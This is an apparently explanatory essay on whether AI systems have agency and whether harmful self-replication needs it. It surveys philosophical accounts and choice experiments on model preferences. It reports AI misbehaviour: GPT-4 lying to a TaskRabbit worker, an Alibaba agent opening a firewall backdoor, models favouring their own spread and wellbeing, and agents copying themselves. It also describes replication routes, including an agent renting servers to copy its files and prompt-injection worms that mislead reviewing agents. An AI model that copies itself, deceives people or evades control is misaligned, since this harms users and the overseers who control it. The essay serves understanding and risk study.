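# Do current AI systems have agency, and does harmful self-replication require it?

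## Agents, goals and replicators: the background

A language model is a computer system trained to predict text. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, memory and a task, so it can act on computers as well as write. People have confused two questions about these systems. One is whether they have agency, meaning the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, and whether any of those goals or desires are their own. The other is whether a system needs agency to copy itself and do harm.

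Sceptics often answer both questions together. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that statistical text predictors have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and so cannot decide to harm anybody. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) re-examines the transcripts behind two famous tests and concludes that today's systems show no sign of goals, desires or a will to survive of their own. If this is right, the fear that a language model will escape and multiply seems to rest on a misunderstanding of what language models are.

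The usual reply to the claim that AI can't be dangerous without goals of its own is that a virus wants nothing either, yet it can do harm. Some sceptics accept this. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, but he also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, because a virus can wreak havoc without wanting to kill anyone. In the magazine article, "dangerous" describes only things that can decide on a goal, though other things can cause damage, so that part of the disagreement is about what "dangerous" means.

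The remaining dispute is partly about timing. Boudry holds that people have so far kept AI completely domesticated, and that animal-like drives might take millions of rounds of selection in the wild to appear. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests without explicit instruction, and that this opens a path to uncontrolled evolution. Neither position depends on current systems wanting to spread.

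### Agency and spread come apart

Accounts of agency range from those that require only flexible pursuit of a goal to those that require beliefs and desires. A fairly permissive account is enough for sorting examples. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree across seven capacities, including representing the surroundings, planning, learning from feedback and acting without outside control. On this account, a robot vacuum that maps a room and switches itself on when the floor gets dusty has a little agency, while a grain of sand tumbling in a current has none, even if it follows a similar path.

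Whether something spreads is separate from whether it is an agent, and all four combinations exist. Artificial agents that spread used to be the hardest examples to find. CleverHans Lab, a machine-learning security group, has now built one in the laboratory. It is a worm (a program that copies itself between computers without a person's help) that uses a language model for its reasoning.

| | Does not spread | Spreads |
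|---|---|---|
| **Little or no agency** | An image classifier, which labels pictures and takes no other action | A flu virus, which infected cells copy |
| **Some agency** | A robot vacuum, which pursues a clean floor and makes no more vacuums | The laboratory worm with a language model inside |

A philosopher with a stricter account of agency could move the vacuum and the worm up a row, but no account of agency would move anything to a different column, because the columns depend only on counting copies. Agency and self-replication probably seem like one property because the agents people know best are animals, which have both.

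### How a language model becomes an agent

Developers start with a neural network, a web of simple arithmetic units whose connections each carry a number called a weight. They feed it text from websites, books and computer code, often trillions of words, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it:

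P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the predictions fit the real text a little better. After many repetitions, a model given "To be or not to" puts most of its probability on "be". To write, the model produces a likely token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text.

This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. It continues almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers train it to do both in the next stage, posttraining. They train the model on selected examples of requests and good replies, then use people's rankings of its answers to make its replies more helpful, honest and harmless. They also train the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps before answering.

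The claim that language models "only predict text" describes how their training begins but is misleading about the resulting system. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this error the redescription fallacy. The claim ignores posttraining and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. They discuss a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers found a readable map of the board inside the model, and when they flipped a square on that map, the model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. Later work suggests that the model arrived at the map through many local rules, some of them conflicting, rather than a single method. These findings don't show that a model wants anything, but they do mean that naming the training objective isn't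 enough to settle whether it does.

A chat model writes its reply and stops. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in an ordinary program that supplies a task and a list of tools, such as a browser or a command line. The model writes out which tool to use and how. The program carries out that step and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or something halts it. Memory, often just a set of text files, carries notes from one session to the next.

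OpenClaw, a free agent framework that appeared in late 2025, has a control loop that includes what *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* describes as a "heartbeat", a mechanism that starts the agent at intervals without a fresh request. Boudry's claim that an AI system will sit there until the end of time if nobody asks it anything is accurate for a bare model, but in practice it no longer holds for an agent with a heartbeat, although a person did choose to switch the heartbeat on.

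According to Chai and Railton's July 2026 update, coding agents and computer-using agents are already used in software engineering, research and business, while robots remain largely in research and early deployment. The underlying models can do many kinds of research work. For *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a theoretical paper on how AI systems evolve, ChatGPT and Claude extended the formal model, derived several of the mathematical results, searched the literature, prepared drafts and repeatedly checked each other's work. The human researchers supplied the original idea and edited throughout.

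### What there is to copy

A replicator is anything that leaves copies of its structure, at a rate that depends on that structure. The idea comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher David Hull, and DNA is the standard case. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* lists the usual measures of a replicator's success: how quickly and accurately it reproduces, how many copies it makes, and how long they last. Its host is the cell, computer, model or person whose resources go into the copying. In AI, at least four structures could be the replicator, so it matters a good deal which one is meant.

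The most obvious thing to copy is a model's weights, since a copy of the weights has all the model's abilities. But the weights take up a lot of space. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay about OpenClaw-like agents, gives the example of a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each, which comes to a terabyte. Uploading it over a slow home connection of ten megabits a second would take about nine days. The copy then needs hardware powerful enough to run it, and some companies have started to guard against theft of weights.

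By contrast, the text files that make one OpenClaw agent distinct from another, including one named SOUL.md, total roughly 50 kilobytes. Even a full megabyte, including history and to-do lists, would cross the same slow connection in about a second. In the essay's example, a user tells her agent to copy itself and goes to bed. Overnight the agent rents a server on her account, installs the free framework, copies its files across and starts the new instance. By morning, two agents have the same personality. The duplicate has no model of its own, so it has to call one run by a company, which can cut it off, at least until the agent switches to another model. It may also have to find money for its bills.

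A prompt, the text that a model receives as input, can be an even smaller replicator. Some passages lead a model to write them out again or to put them where another model will read them. The text is then the replicator, and each model that reads it is a host. Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, expected the first such outbreak in open-source software projects that let AI tools review code automatically. The warning followed an incident in which an attacker planted text that misled a reviewing agent, which led to OpenClaw being installed on about 4,000 users' machines. Lemmer-Webber considered the incident the first real hint of a worm rather than an actual one.

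Some personas, the characters that models enact in conversation, spread because people post text that brings out the same character in someone else's chatbot. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the biology of parasites to such cases, argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information and the persona is only a symptom. The pattern can live in both models and people, and is "more like a virus than a bacterium" because it cannot move or act by itself. It is also not tied to one set of weights. In the *Persona self-replication experiment*, researchers had a persona from online communities direct its own transfer from a specially trained version of GPT-4o to the ordinary version, and then to Llama, a model from a different company.

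A company could therefore guard its weights perfectly and still see agents or personas multiply on top of them.

### Where an apparent goal comes from

Before GPT-4's release, testers reported that when the model got stuck on one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, it hired a human worker through the site TaskRabbit and claimed to have a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold the story as proof that AI can manipulate people. According to transcripts that Quanta Magazine examined, the testers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account, a false name and a credit card, and nudged it when it lost track of the task. The model did come up with the excuse about its eyesight, so the fairest reading seems to be that it supplied some of the means to a goal the testers had set.

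Chai and Railton say that someone else sets most agents' goals at present, though the system is free to form sub-goals. Researchers disagree about how far those sub-goals might reach. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta that any sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it has to survive to finish its task. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that a person sent to fetch coffee does not begin by hoarding the world's resources. Even if Hinton is right, the agent would at first seek survival as a means to a goal that someone else had chosen.

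Goals may also come from training. If human raters prefer agreeable answers, posttraining may leave a model with a standing tendency to please, whatever the user asked for. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term "implicit agency" for models that act as though they had goals of their own, and treats it as a root cause of flattery and many other behaviours. It opens with an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that connected to an outside address and in effect opened a backdoor in the company's firewall. On its own, this is weak evidence that the agent had a goal of its own. The agent may have carried over a tendency to acquire resources from training, or it may have made the connection as a step in its assigned task, and the two would look much the same from outside.

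Something can behave as if it aimed to spread when it has no aim at all. A chain letter does not try to reach anyone, but the versions that people forward are the ones that survive. Developers can unintentionally produce the same effect by testing many variants of a model and keeping those that score well. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* treats that choice as the counterpart of reproductive success in nature. A pattern can even spread in ways that conflict with the intentions of the character it produces, and *Persona Parasitology* allows that a persona might sincerely favour peaceful coexistence while the pattern behind it exploits the people who carry it.

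One can roughly tell these cases apart by changing the circumstances. A goal that came from the user should disappear when the instruction is removed. A goal that training produced should reappear under unrelated instructions, and the system should find another way to pursue it if the first is blocked. A chain letter can't find another way, so it stops spreading when blocked unless a variant that gets past the obstacle already happens to be circulating.

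Boudry complains that the everyday word "goal" hides the difference between the deep, self-preserving drives of animals and the narrow targets that people give to machines. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Fortune (2026) that phrases such as "going rogue" make AI harder to control than it already is.

### Harm without intent

Harm from replication here means any loss of health, money, computing capacity or trust to people or other hosts, whether or not anything intended it. Mitchell, who doubts that current systems have any will to survive, told Quanta that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it were only playing a role.

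Harmful self-replication does not require intelligence either. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of earlier work by Müller and colleagues, gives the example of rabies, which has no brain but manipulates the mammals it infects. They add that a replicator need not attack anybody. If it copies itself efficiently and uses resources that people also depend on, it will eventually take some that they need. This assumes that the number of copies grows, which requires each copy to make, on average, more than one working copy before someone removes it. For agents that spread as text files, *Personality self-replicators* predicts scams, phishing, spam and stolen computing time, which would be closer to the harm from computer viruses than to a threat to civilisation.

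How much harm a replicator does may depend on its host. Boudry points out that parasites almost never kill off their host populations and that viruses often grow milder over time. *Persona Parasitology* offers reasoning that suggests this pattern has limits. A persona that spreads through a long relationship with its user depends on that user continuing to function, which favours milder strains. One that passes directly between AI systems does not depend on a user in this way, so its spread does not select against harm to people.

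## Philosophical arguments about whether language models are agents

A persona can spread and do harm without aiming at anything, so we can't conclude from its spread that the model behind it is an agent. Philosophers have addressed the question more directly by stating what agency requires and checking whether language models meet those requirements. Their conclusions depend mostly on which account of agency they start from, but also on whether they are considering a bare model or a tool-using system. Permissive accounts tend to count tool-using systems as agents and leave bare models in doubt, while stricter accounts exclude both.

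### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's account is probably the best known of the permissive ones. To take the intentional stance towards something is to predict its behaviour by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. List (2025) reports in *Can AI systems have free will?* that Dennett counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system. Applying this test doesn't require examining the system's internal workings.

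The stance works fairly well on a chat model. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that one can guess what ChatGPT will reply by treating it as an assistant that wants to be helpful, honest and harmless. The stance works less well on a base model, which tends to drift between voices and personalities. It probably works best on a coding agent, which breaks a task into parts, runs tests and changes its plan when a test fails. Someone who knows the task and the state of the code can often predict what the agent will try next, which nobody could work out by hand from the model's billions of weights.

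One objection to the intentional stance is that it counts too many things as agents. For example, we can say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is at 18. List replies that successful prediction is evidence of agency, not its definition, and that explaining a system as an agent must also work clearly better than the alternatives. A thermostat is easier to understand as a switch, and a chess program can be described equally well as a rule that maps each position to a move, so neither qualifies. A tool-using language model is a much better candidate, because the mechanical explanation of its behaviour is currently too complicated to use. If researchers found a simple one, the evidence for the model's agency would weaken even though the model had not changed, which would be strange if prediction defined agency.

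Another worry is that the stance may predict a character rather than the model. Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest treating a chatbot's talk as role play, so that people can use words like "believes" about it in the way they use them about someone in a novel. Shevlin thinks that this leaves something unexplained. We can predict a character in a play because an actor or a writer with a real mind has worked out how the character would behave. If no mind stands behind the chatbot, something else has to explain why the predictions come out right. Patterns in human writing might be enough for a base model. Current assistants are harder to explain this way, since they keep a steady manner while dealing with images, search results and other fresh input. (According to the persona selection model, posttraining mostly picks out one of the characters that a base model can already play.)

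A model's descriptions of its own mind are little evidence of whether it is an agent. Human writing often mentions feelings and wishes, so a model trained on it would mention them too, whether or not it had any. Shevlin recalls a Claude model that Anthropic put in charge of an office vending machine. The model wrote that it had visited an address in person and that it would make deliveries wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

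### Beliefs and desires

On a belief-desire account, an agent acts on representations of how things are and how they should be. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) apply two versions of this account to language models. Interpretationists such as Dennett attribute beliefs and desires to a system because doing so makes the best sense of its behaviour. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor also require inner states that stand for things in the world and play the right part in producing the behaviour.

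Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models have inner representations. In the Othello model, for example, a second network could read off whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But having a representation isn't enough for having a belief. Millière and Buckner describe an attempt to train detectors to find the state that marks a statement as true inside a model. The detectors did worse than chance on negations of the statements they had learned from. They had apparently picked up something shallower, such as whether a sentence sounded like one from Wikipedia. These detectors failed to find beliefs, but models may still have them.

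It is harder to show that language models have desires. A small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that it has a psychology. One reply they sketch is that each conversation might create a separate agent, so that one wants to write a poem and the next wants to win at chess. Another is that the model might have a single stable desire, such as a desire to please the user, and its outputs vary because users want different things. Changing the task would help distinguish these possibilities, since only a stable desire should carry over.

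A language model on its own can't do much except write, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this rules out agency, because a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. They cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the responder accepts or refuses. One version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers if it had already played the responder. That might be strategic thinking, but the earlier conversation could also have influenced its offers without any strategy.

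Coding agents provide much richer evidence of agency, because they work towards one result over many steps. Goldstein and Levinstein still leave the question open, because users set the agent's goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour reflects pretraining, posttraining, the developer's instructions and the user's request, with no clear ranking among them.

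Having goals set by others doesn't seem to rule out agency, since employees pursue goals that their employers set (although they usually have their own reasons for taking the job). The objection that models start each session as blank slates no longer holds for agents like OpenClaw, which keep notes between sessions. The lack of a ranking is a more serious objection, because if an agent has only unranked tendencies, there may be no answer to what it wants when two of them conflict.

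### Free will without mystery

List extends the belief-desire account into a test for free will. To pass, a system must be an intentional agent, it must have alternative courses of action, and its beliefs and goals must control what it does.

List argues that a deterministic computer can meet the requirement of alternatives, because what is possible depends on the level of description. The machine's exact state allows only one next step. But a higher-level description of the agent's goals, beliefs and situation can fit two exact states, one that always leads to action A and another that always leads to action B. Someone who knows only the higher-level description can't rule out either action. On this view, the higher level is where we talk about choices, whether by people or machines. A sceptic will answer that both actions seem possible only because we don't know the details. List replies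 that the best explanations of choice, including human choice, are stated at the higher level.

Whether a state controls behaviour depends on two conditionals. A committee member's intention to vote yes controls her arm if she wouldn't have raised it without the intention, and if she would still have raised it with the intention in slightly different circumstances. Researchers can test for something like this in a language model. The Othello experiment did so for a belief-like state by flipping a square in the model's internal representation of the board. To show the same for goals, researchers would have to find the state that represents a goal, change it, and see the system work towards the new goal by whatever means the situation allowed.

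List offers criteria and doesn't judge any particular system, but he thinks there are good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. The objection that they act only when prompted doesn't persuade him, because a hibernating animal is inactive for months and is still an agent when it wakes. On this view, a bare model could have free will at most while it is producing an answer, and an agent on a long task has many more opportunities to show it. He also argues that corporations meet the same three conditions, and readers who find that absurd will probably want a stricter account for AI as well.

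### Butlin's test: choosing steps for what they lead to

Patrick Butlin's criterion for agency concerns learning more than interpretation. As Millière and Buckner explain it, a system counts as an agent if it responds to the "instrumental value" of what it does, so that it can learn to choose an action because it will help reach a goal several steps later. For example, a chess program that meets this criterion gives up its queen because the sacrifice helps to win the game, while another program might do so because strong players often do in similar positions.

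A base model seems to fail Butlin's test. During pretraining, the algorithm feeds the network the real text at every position, whatever the network predicted, so the network never learns from the consequences of its own outputs. Posttraining changes this when developers reward a whole answer or a completed task, because the early steps then become more likely as a result of the outcome they led to. Millière and Buckner judge that many language-model agents arguably pass, especially those trained on human preferences or equipped with memory and the ability to review their own work. They also cite evidence that a network trained on chess looks several moves ahead. This evidence is suggestive for Butlin's purposes, but looking ahead could also be a by-product of predicting good players well.

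Butlin requires more for desires than for agency. To have desires, a system must use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most current agents don't meet this standard because designers specify their goals. An AI system could therefore be an agent, choosing steps for the sake of a result, without having any desires. So AI systems could be agents even if Boudry is right that they want nothing beyond what people programmed into them.

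Leonard Dung prefers to treat agency as having several dimensions, much as Chai and Railton do. In Millière and Buckner's summary, language models score low on autonomy because they wait for prompts, and low on efficacy because they have no direct physical effects. They do better on goal-directedness. An agent with control of a computer and a heartbeat that prompts it on a schedule would score higher than a chat model on autonomy and efficacy, even with the same weights.

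### The embodied account

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) firmly conclude that language models are not agents. They start from the idea of an agent as "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms". Their standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which meets three conditions.

Individuality, one proposed condition for agency, requires a system to produce or at least maintain itself, and in doing so to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A bacterium meets this condition because its metabolism makes its parts and the membrane around them. A language model, by contrast, depends on people and their equipment to create and maintain it. It's also hard to say whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the fixed set of operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever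 it is processing.

Normativity means that the system's own way of existing makes some things good or bad for it. A bacterium can die, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad, whether or not an observer judges them so. A language model faces no such risk. Developers choose the measure of error used to train it, and users choose its tasks. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often find its mistakes when asked but doesn't notice them unprompted. That is less true of coding agents that run tests and fix what fails. The standard for passing those tests still comes from outside the agent, so the objection applies to them too, though less strongly.

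Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the source of its interactions with its environment. When a nurse looks after a hospital patient, the result is good by the patient's own standards, but the patient isn't the one acting. The bacterium does act, because it moves itself and regulates what it absorbs. A bare language model mostly reacts to prompts. Memory, planning and tools bring it closer to meeting the condition, because its earlier output becomes part of what it responds to later. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore allow that language models partly meet this condition, but they don't think this makes up for failing the others.

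They argue that a model's output looks purposeful because people with purposes wrote the training text and further training kept the output within limits that people find sensible. On this view, the output has the structure of purposeful behaviour, but nothing is at stake for the system that produces it.

This embodied account doesn't strictly require biology. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a network of habits can sustain itself as a metabolism does, and they think human identity works like this. So an artificial system could in principle count as an agent. An AI system that had to earn the money for its own server or stop running would be closer to the bacterium's situation than ChatGPT is. On this account, having to keep itself going could sometimes be what gives a system goals of its own. People tend to imagine the opposite order, in which an AI system first acquires a goal of its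 own and then tries to survive.

### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, also reaches a firm no, by a route that has nothing to do with metabolism. The argument concerns moral responsibility:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard an action as one's own.
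3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, lack intrinsic intentionality and can't regard actions as their own.
5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The link between responsibility and commitment is based on ordinary cases. We blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend, but not someone who knocks a person over during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver is committed to the act and can answer for it, even if the answer is a bad one.

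Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something. A thought that there is a dog in the yard is about the dog, and it means something to the person who has it. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet calls the thought's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. Making a promise requires the intrinsic kind, because the person has to understand what she has promised and be able to recognise later if she has broken her word.

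In the step about free will, Keshet describes a free person as one who acts for reasons and is responsible for the result, even if physics determined it. Freedom in this sense does not require unpredictability, which makes the argument harder to dismiss than older ones that denied free will to computers because they follow rules.

The claim about transformers carries most of the weight, and it is where the sampling comes in. At each step a model gives every possible token i a score zᵢ, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

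pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature setting. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Unlikely tokens come up more often at a high temperature, and as T approaches zero, the chance of drawing the top-scoring token approaches 100%. Keshet argues that this random draw involves no weighing of options and no commitment to the outcome, though it may look like a choice among alternatives. The same applies to reasoning models that write several candidate answers and pick one by score or majority vote.

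This argument is right about the random draw, but hardly anyone disagrees with that. List also denies that free will requires unpredictability. A developer can switch off the randomness, and it would be odd if a model gained or lost agency as a result. If a language model does anything like choosing, it must do so in the computation that produces the scores, so the argument has to hold for that computation.

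Keshet gives several reasons to think that nothing has meaning for a language model. One is that training rewards matching the statistics of language rather than truth or understanding. On its own, this argument comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because a system may learn to represent the world in order to predict text about it. Another is John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who follows rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese. Barandiaran and Almendros agree that language models aren't agents, but are wary of relying on this thought experiment. They calculate that a person doing one multiplication every ten seconds, forty hours a week, would need about 500 million years to do GPT-3's work on a single short summary. Intuitions about a man with a rulebook may not apply at that scale.

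Another objection to treating language models as agents is that a model trained on text knows words only through other words. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats caused people to write about cats, so the model has an indirect causal link to cats, and that many models now take in images too. Keshet replies that such models still rely heavily on text and often describe things that aren't in the picture. This shows that their grasp of images is unreliable, but not obviously that they have none.

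Keshet's strongest ground is probably that models do not own what they say. A model may insist in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and defend breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding. Goldstein and Levinstein worry about the same instability. Researchers can measure it, and a model that held to its commitments across conversations would be evidence against Keshet's claim.

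Functionalists object that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so a system with the right organisation has the state, whether it runs on neurons or chips. Keshet responds that matching inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But most functionalists also care about the organisation inside, so this doesn't really answer their objection. Shevlin makes a related point using the neuroscientist David Marr's argument that the same system can be described by what it is for, the procedure it follows and the hardware that carries out the procedure. A description of a language model as matrix multiplication doesn't rule out a psychological one, any more than a description of a person's neurons does.

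Compatibilists, who think that free will can exist in a deterministic world, object that what counts is whether a system responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this standard but denies that language models meet it, on the grounds that statistical correlations govern what they do. But a coding agent may rewrite a function because a test has failed. The failed test is a good reason to rewrite the function, and the agent would have left it alone if the test had passed. Keshet would answer that the agent doesn't recognise the failure *as* a reason. It's hard to say what observation would distinguish recognising a reason from merely responding to it, unless recognition means something measurable, such as giving the same consideration the same weight in similar cases.

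Even if every step holds, it follows only that nobody should blame a language model, and that responsibility stays with the people who design, deploy and use it. A system can pursue a goal without being an appropriate target of blame. List thinks that great apes have free will but mostly lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires, and something similar seems possible for an AI agent.

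### Models as libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and others think it is a mistake to compare language models to minds. They see the models as cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, which let people draw on what other people have known and said. On this view, a model's sentences mean something because of the people who used those words first, and the model itself has no more opinions or wants than a library does.

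In 2024, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raised a difficulty for this view that they call the novel reference problem. Suppose a coding agent finds a fault that nobody had noticed, names it "the midnight bug" and uses the name in its notes. The name refers to that fault, but no earlier writer used it that way, so the model could not have borrowed the reference from anyone. The natural explanation is that the agent meant the name to refer to the fault, and so had an intention. Goldstein and Levinstein report the conclusion that some outputs can be meaningful only if models are genuine speakers.

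Defenders of the library view can reply that the engineer who reads the notes gives the name its reference by adopting it, although the name seems to have picked out the fault before anyone read it. They can also say that a model belongs to our linguistic community and that this is enough for its words to mean something, though the community had no practice of using this name. Millière and Buckner mention a more drastic option, accepting that a model's outputs are literally meaningless and only serve as props in a useful game of make-believe. That is hard to accept, given that the engineer can use the notes to find the bug. These problems show that borrowing from human authors can't easily account for everything models write, though they don't prove that models have desires.

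Barandiaran and Almendros describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". They note that, unusually for a library, it takes commands in ordinary language and can issue commands to itself and to other models when developers connect it to tools. The comparison is a good account of where a model's knowledge comes from, but it is much less helpful for predicting what a tool-using agent will do with a company's files.

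### Agency as a social relation

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people grant each other in their dealings, and that it always involves somebody being accountable. They think it is wrong to look for agency in the system itself, as in all the accounts above. Inspecting a model's weights could not reveal such a status. Some languages, including Samoan, mark the doer of an action in their grammar, which gives anthropologists a record of whom speakers treat as agents.

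Their account divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers the ability to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability covers praise and blame, and the right and duty to act. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of software and robotic agents from the 1990s and found that all six included some flexibility, but only one included any accountability.

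Timaite and Castelle test current AI agents with questions for users. Would you blame the agent for a failure, and would blaming it make any difference? Can it answer for what it did, or does it only produce an explanation afterwards? Would you give it a gift and expect one back? As long as these questions sound absurd, Timaite and Castelle see very little agency in the many products sold as "agents". That status could change, as it has for self-driving cars in California, which granted them a limited licence to act on the road and then took it away. They also warn that companies may find it convenient to call a product an agent when something goes wrong.

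Their account is most useful for questions of blame, where it leads to much the same practical advice as Keshet's. It is less useful for predicting behaviour, because whether an AI agent will keep looking for a way around a blocked connection doesn't depend on whether society holds it accountable. Even on their account, some of the facts about agency seem to be facts about the system, since the flexibility half describes what the system itself can do. They do usefully warn experimenters that a researcher who tells a model to achieve something at all costs, and then reports that it schemed, was treating it as an agent with duties before the experiment began.

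### Which disagreements are about the facts

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that asking whether a computer can think is about as interesting as asking whether a submarine can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and engineers learn nothing from the difference. Shevlin largely accepts the point and distinguishes deep mental words from shallower ones. Deep words, such as "nausea", apply only to things with the right inner workings. Shallower words, such as "belief" and perhaps "desire", apply to anything that functions in the right way.

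Much of the disagreement about agency is over what the word means. Suppose everyone agreed on every fact about a coding agent, including how it learned, what its inner states do and how it behaves under pressure. Butlin could still call it an agent because it selects steps for what they lead to. Barandiaran and Almendros would refuse because it doesn't maintain itself, and Timaite and Castelle would ask who is responsible for it. The choice of definition doesn't change what the system does, but it still matters because it affects whom courts hold liable and how far users trust a chatbot.

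Other disagreements are about facts that argument alone can't settle. Experiments can test whether a model pursues the same ends when its instructions are reworded, whether it has an inner state that represents a goal, whether changing that state redirects its behaviour, and whether it gives up something to get what it says it prefers. Argument can still show that some inferences are bad, such as concluding that a model has no goals because it predicts tokens, or that it is sad because it says so.

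If Keshet's intrinsic meaning makes no difference to what a system does or how its parts interact, no experiment will detect it, and people will keep disagreeing about whether a system has it. Nobody needs to resolve that disagreement to predict whether a system will pursue a goal or copy itself.

| Account | What agency takes | Bare language model | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Behaviour that beliefs and desires predict well | Partly: chat models more than base models | Yes |
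| Belief and desire, in Goldstein and Levinstein | Representations of the world and stable goals that guide action | Representations yes, desires doubtful | Open, with stronger evidence |
| Free will, in List | Intentional agency, alternatives and control | Possible while it produces an answer | Possible, and more plausible on long tasks |
| Butlin's instrumental value | Learning to select steps because they serve a goal | Base model probably not | Arguably yes, but mostly without desires |
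| Embodied, in Barandiaran and Almendros | Individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry | No | No, though closer on asymmetry |
| Commitment, in Keshet | Intrinsic meaning and ownership of one's actions | No | No |
| Library view | A speaker with intentions, rather than a store of what others said | No | No, but new names are hard to explain |
| Social relation, in Timaite and Castelle | Flexibility, and accountability that others grant | No | Not at present, though society could grant it |

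## Choice experiments: do language models act on the preferences they state?

On a belief-desire account, a desire must move the system that has it to act. A model's statement that it would rather save pandas than cobras doesn't by itself show that it has such a desire. Researchers have asked language models many questions of this kind and found the answers surprisingly orderly. Experiments on whether the preferences in those answers affect anything else the models do have had mixed results.

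### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models descriptions of two states of the world, asked which they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first, and repeated it to get a frequency for each pair. They then fitted a utility to every outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² that allows for wavering. The predicted chance that the model picks x over y is

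P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of zero into 50% and a large positive gap into nearly 100%.

Suppose a model picks saving 60 pandas over saving 60 cobras 84% of the time, and saving 60 cobras over saving 60 cockroaches 69% of the time (these numbers are invented). Suppose also, for simplicity, that every outcome has a variance of one half, which makes the formula's denominator 1. Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, so pandas are one unit above cobras, and cobras are half a unit above cockroaches. Only the differences matter, so we can put cockroaches at 0, cobras at 0.5 and pandas at 1.5. The formula then predicts that the model will pick pandas over cockroaches Φ(1.5), or about 93%, of the time, even though that comparison wasn't used in the fitting.

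If the model does pick pandas over cockroaches about 93% of the time, a single scale describes all three choices. If it instead picks cockroaches 60% of the time, its preferences form a cycle that no three utilities can reproduce. Researchers test for transitivity by looking for such cycles. With hundreds of outcomes, they fit the utilities to some of the pairs and test how well those utilities predict the model's choices on the rest.

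### Orderly answers

Mazeika and colleagues ran this procedure on 23 models with 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes had circular preferences. The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately, and larger models valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results. A simple detector could estimate an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity.

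GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the model might deny preferring one country's people to another's. In work they called preliminary, the researchers also scored outcomes by how much each would spread AIs similar to the model, and found that many models' utilities rose moderately with that score.

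Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". They reason that opinions parroted from training text would be inconsistent, whereas these choices are coherent across unrelated topics, and that presumably nobody trained GPT-4o to have an exchange rate between nationalities. They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

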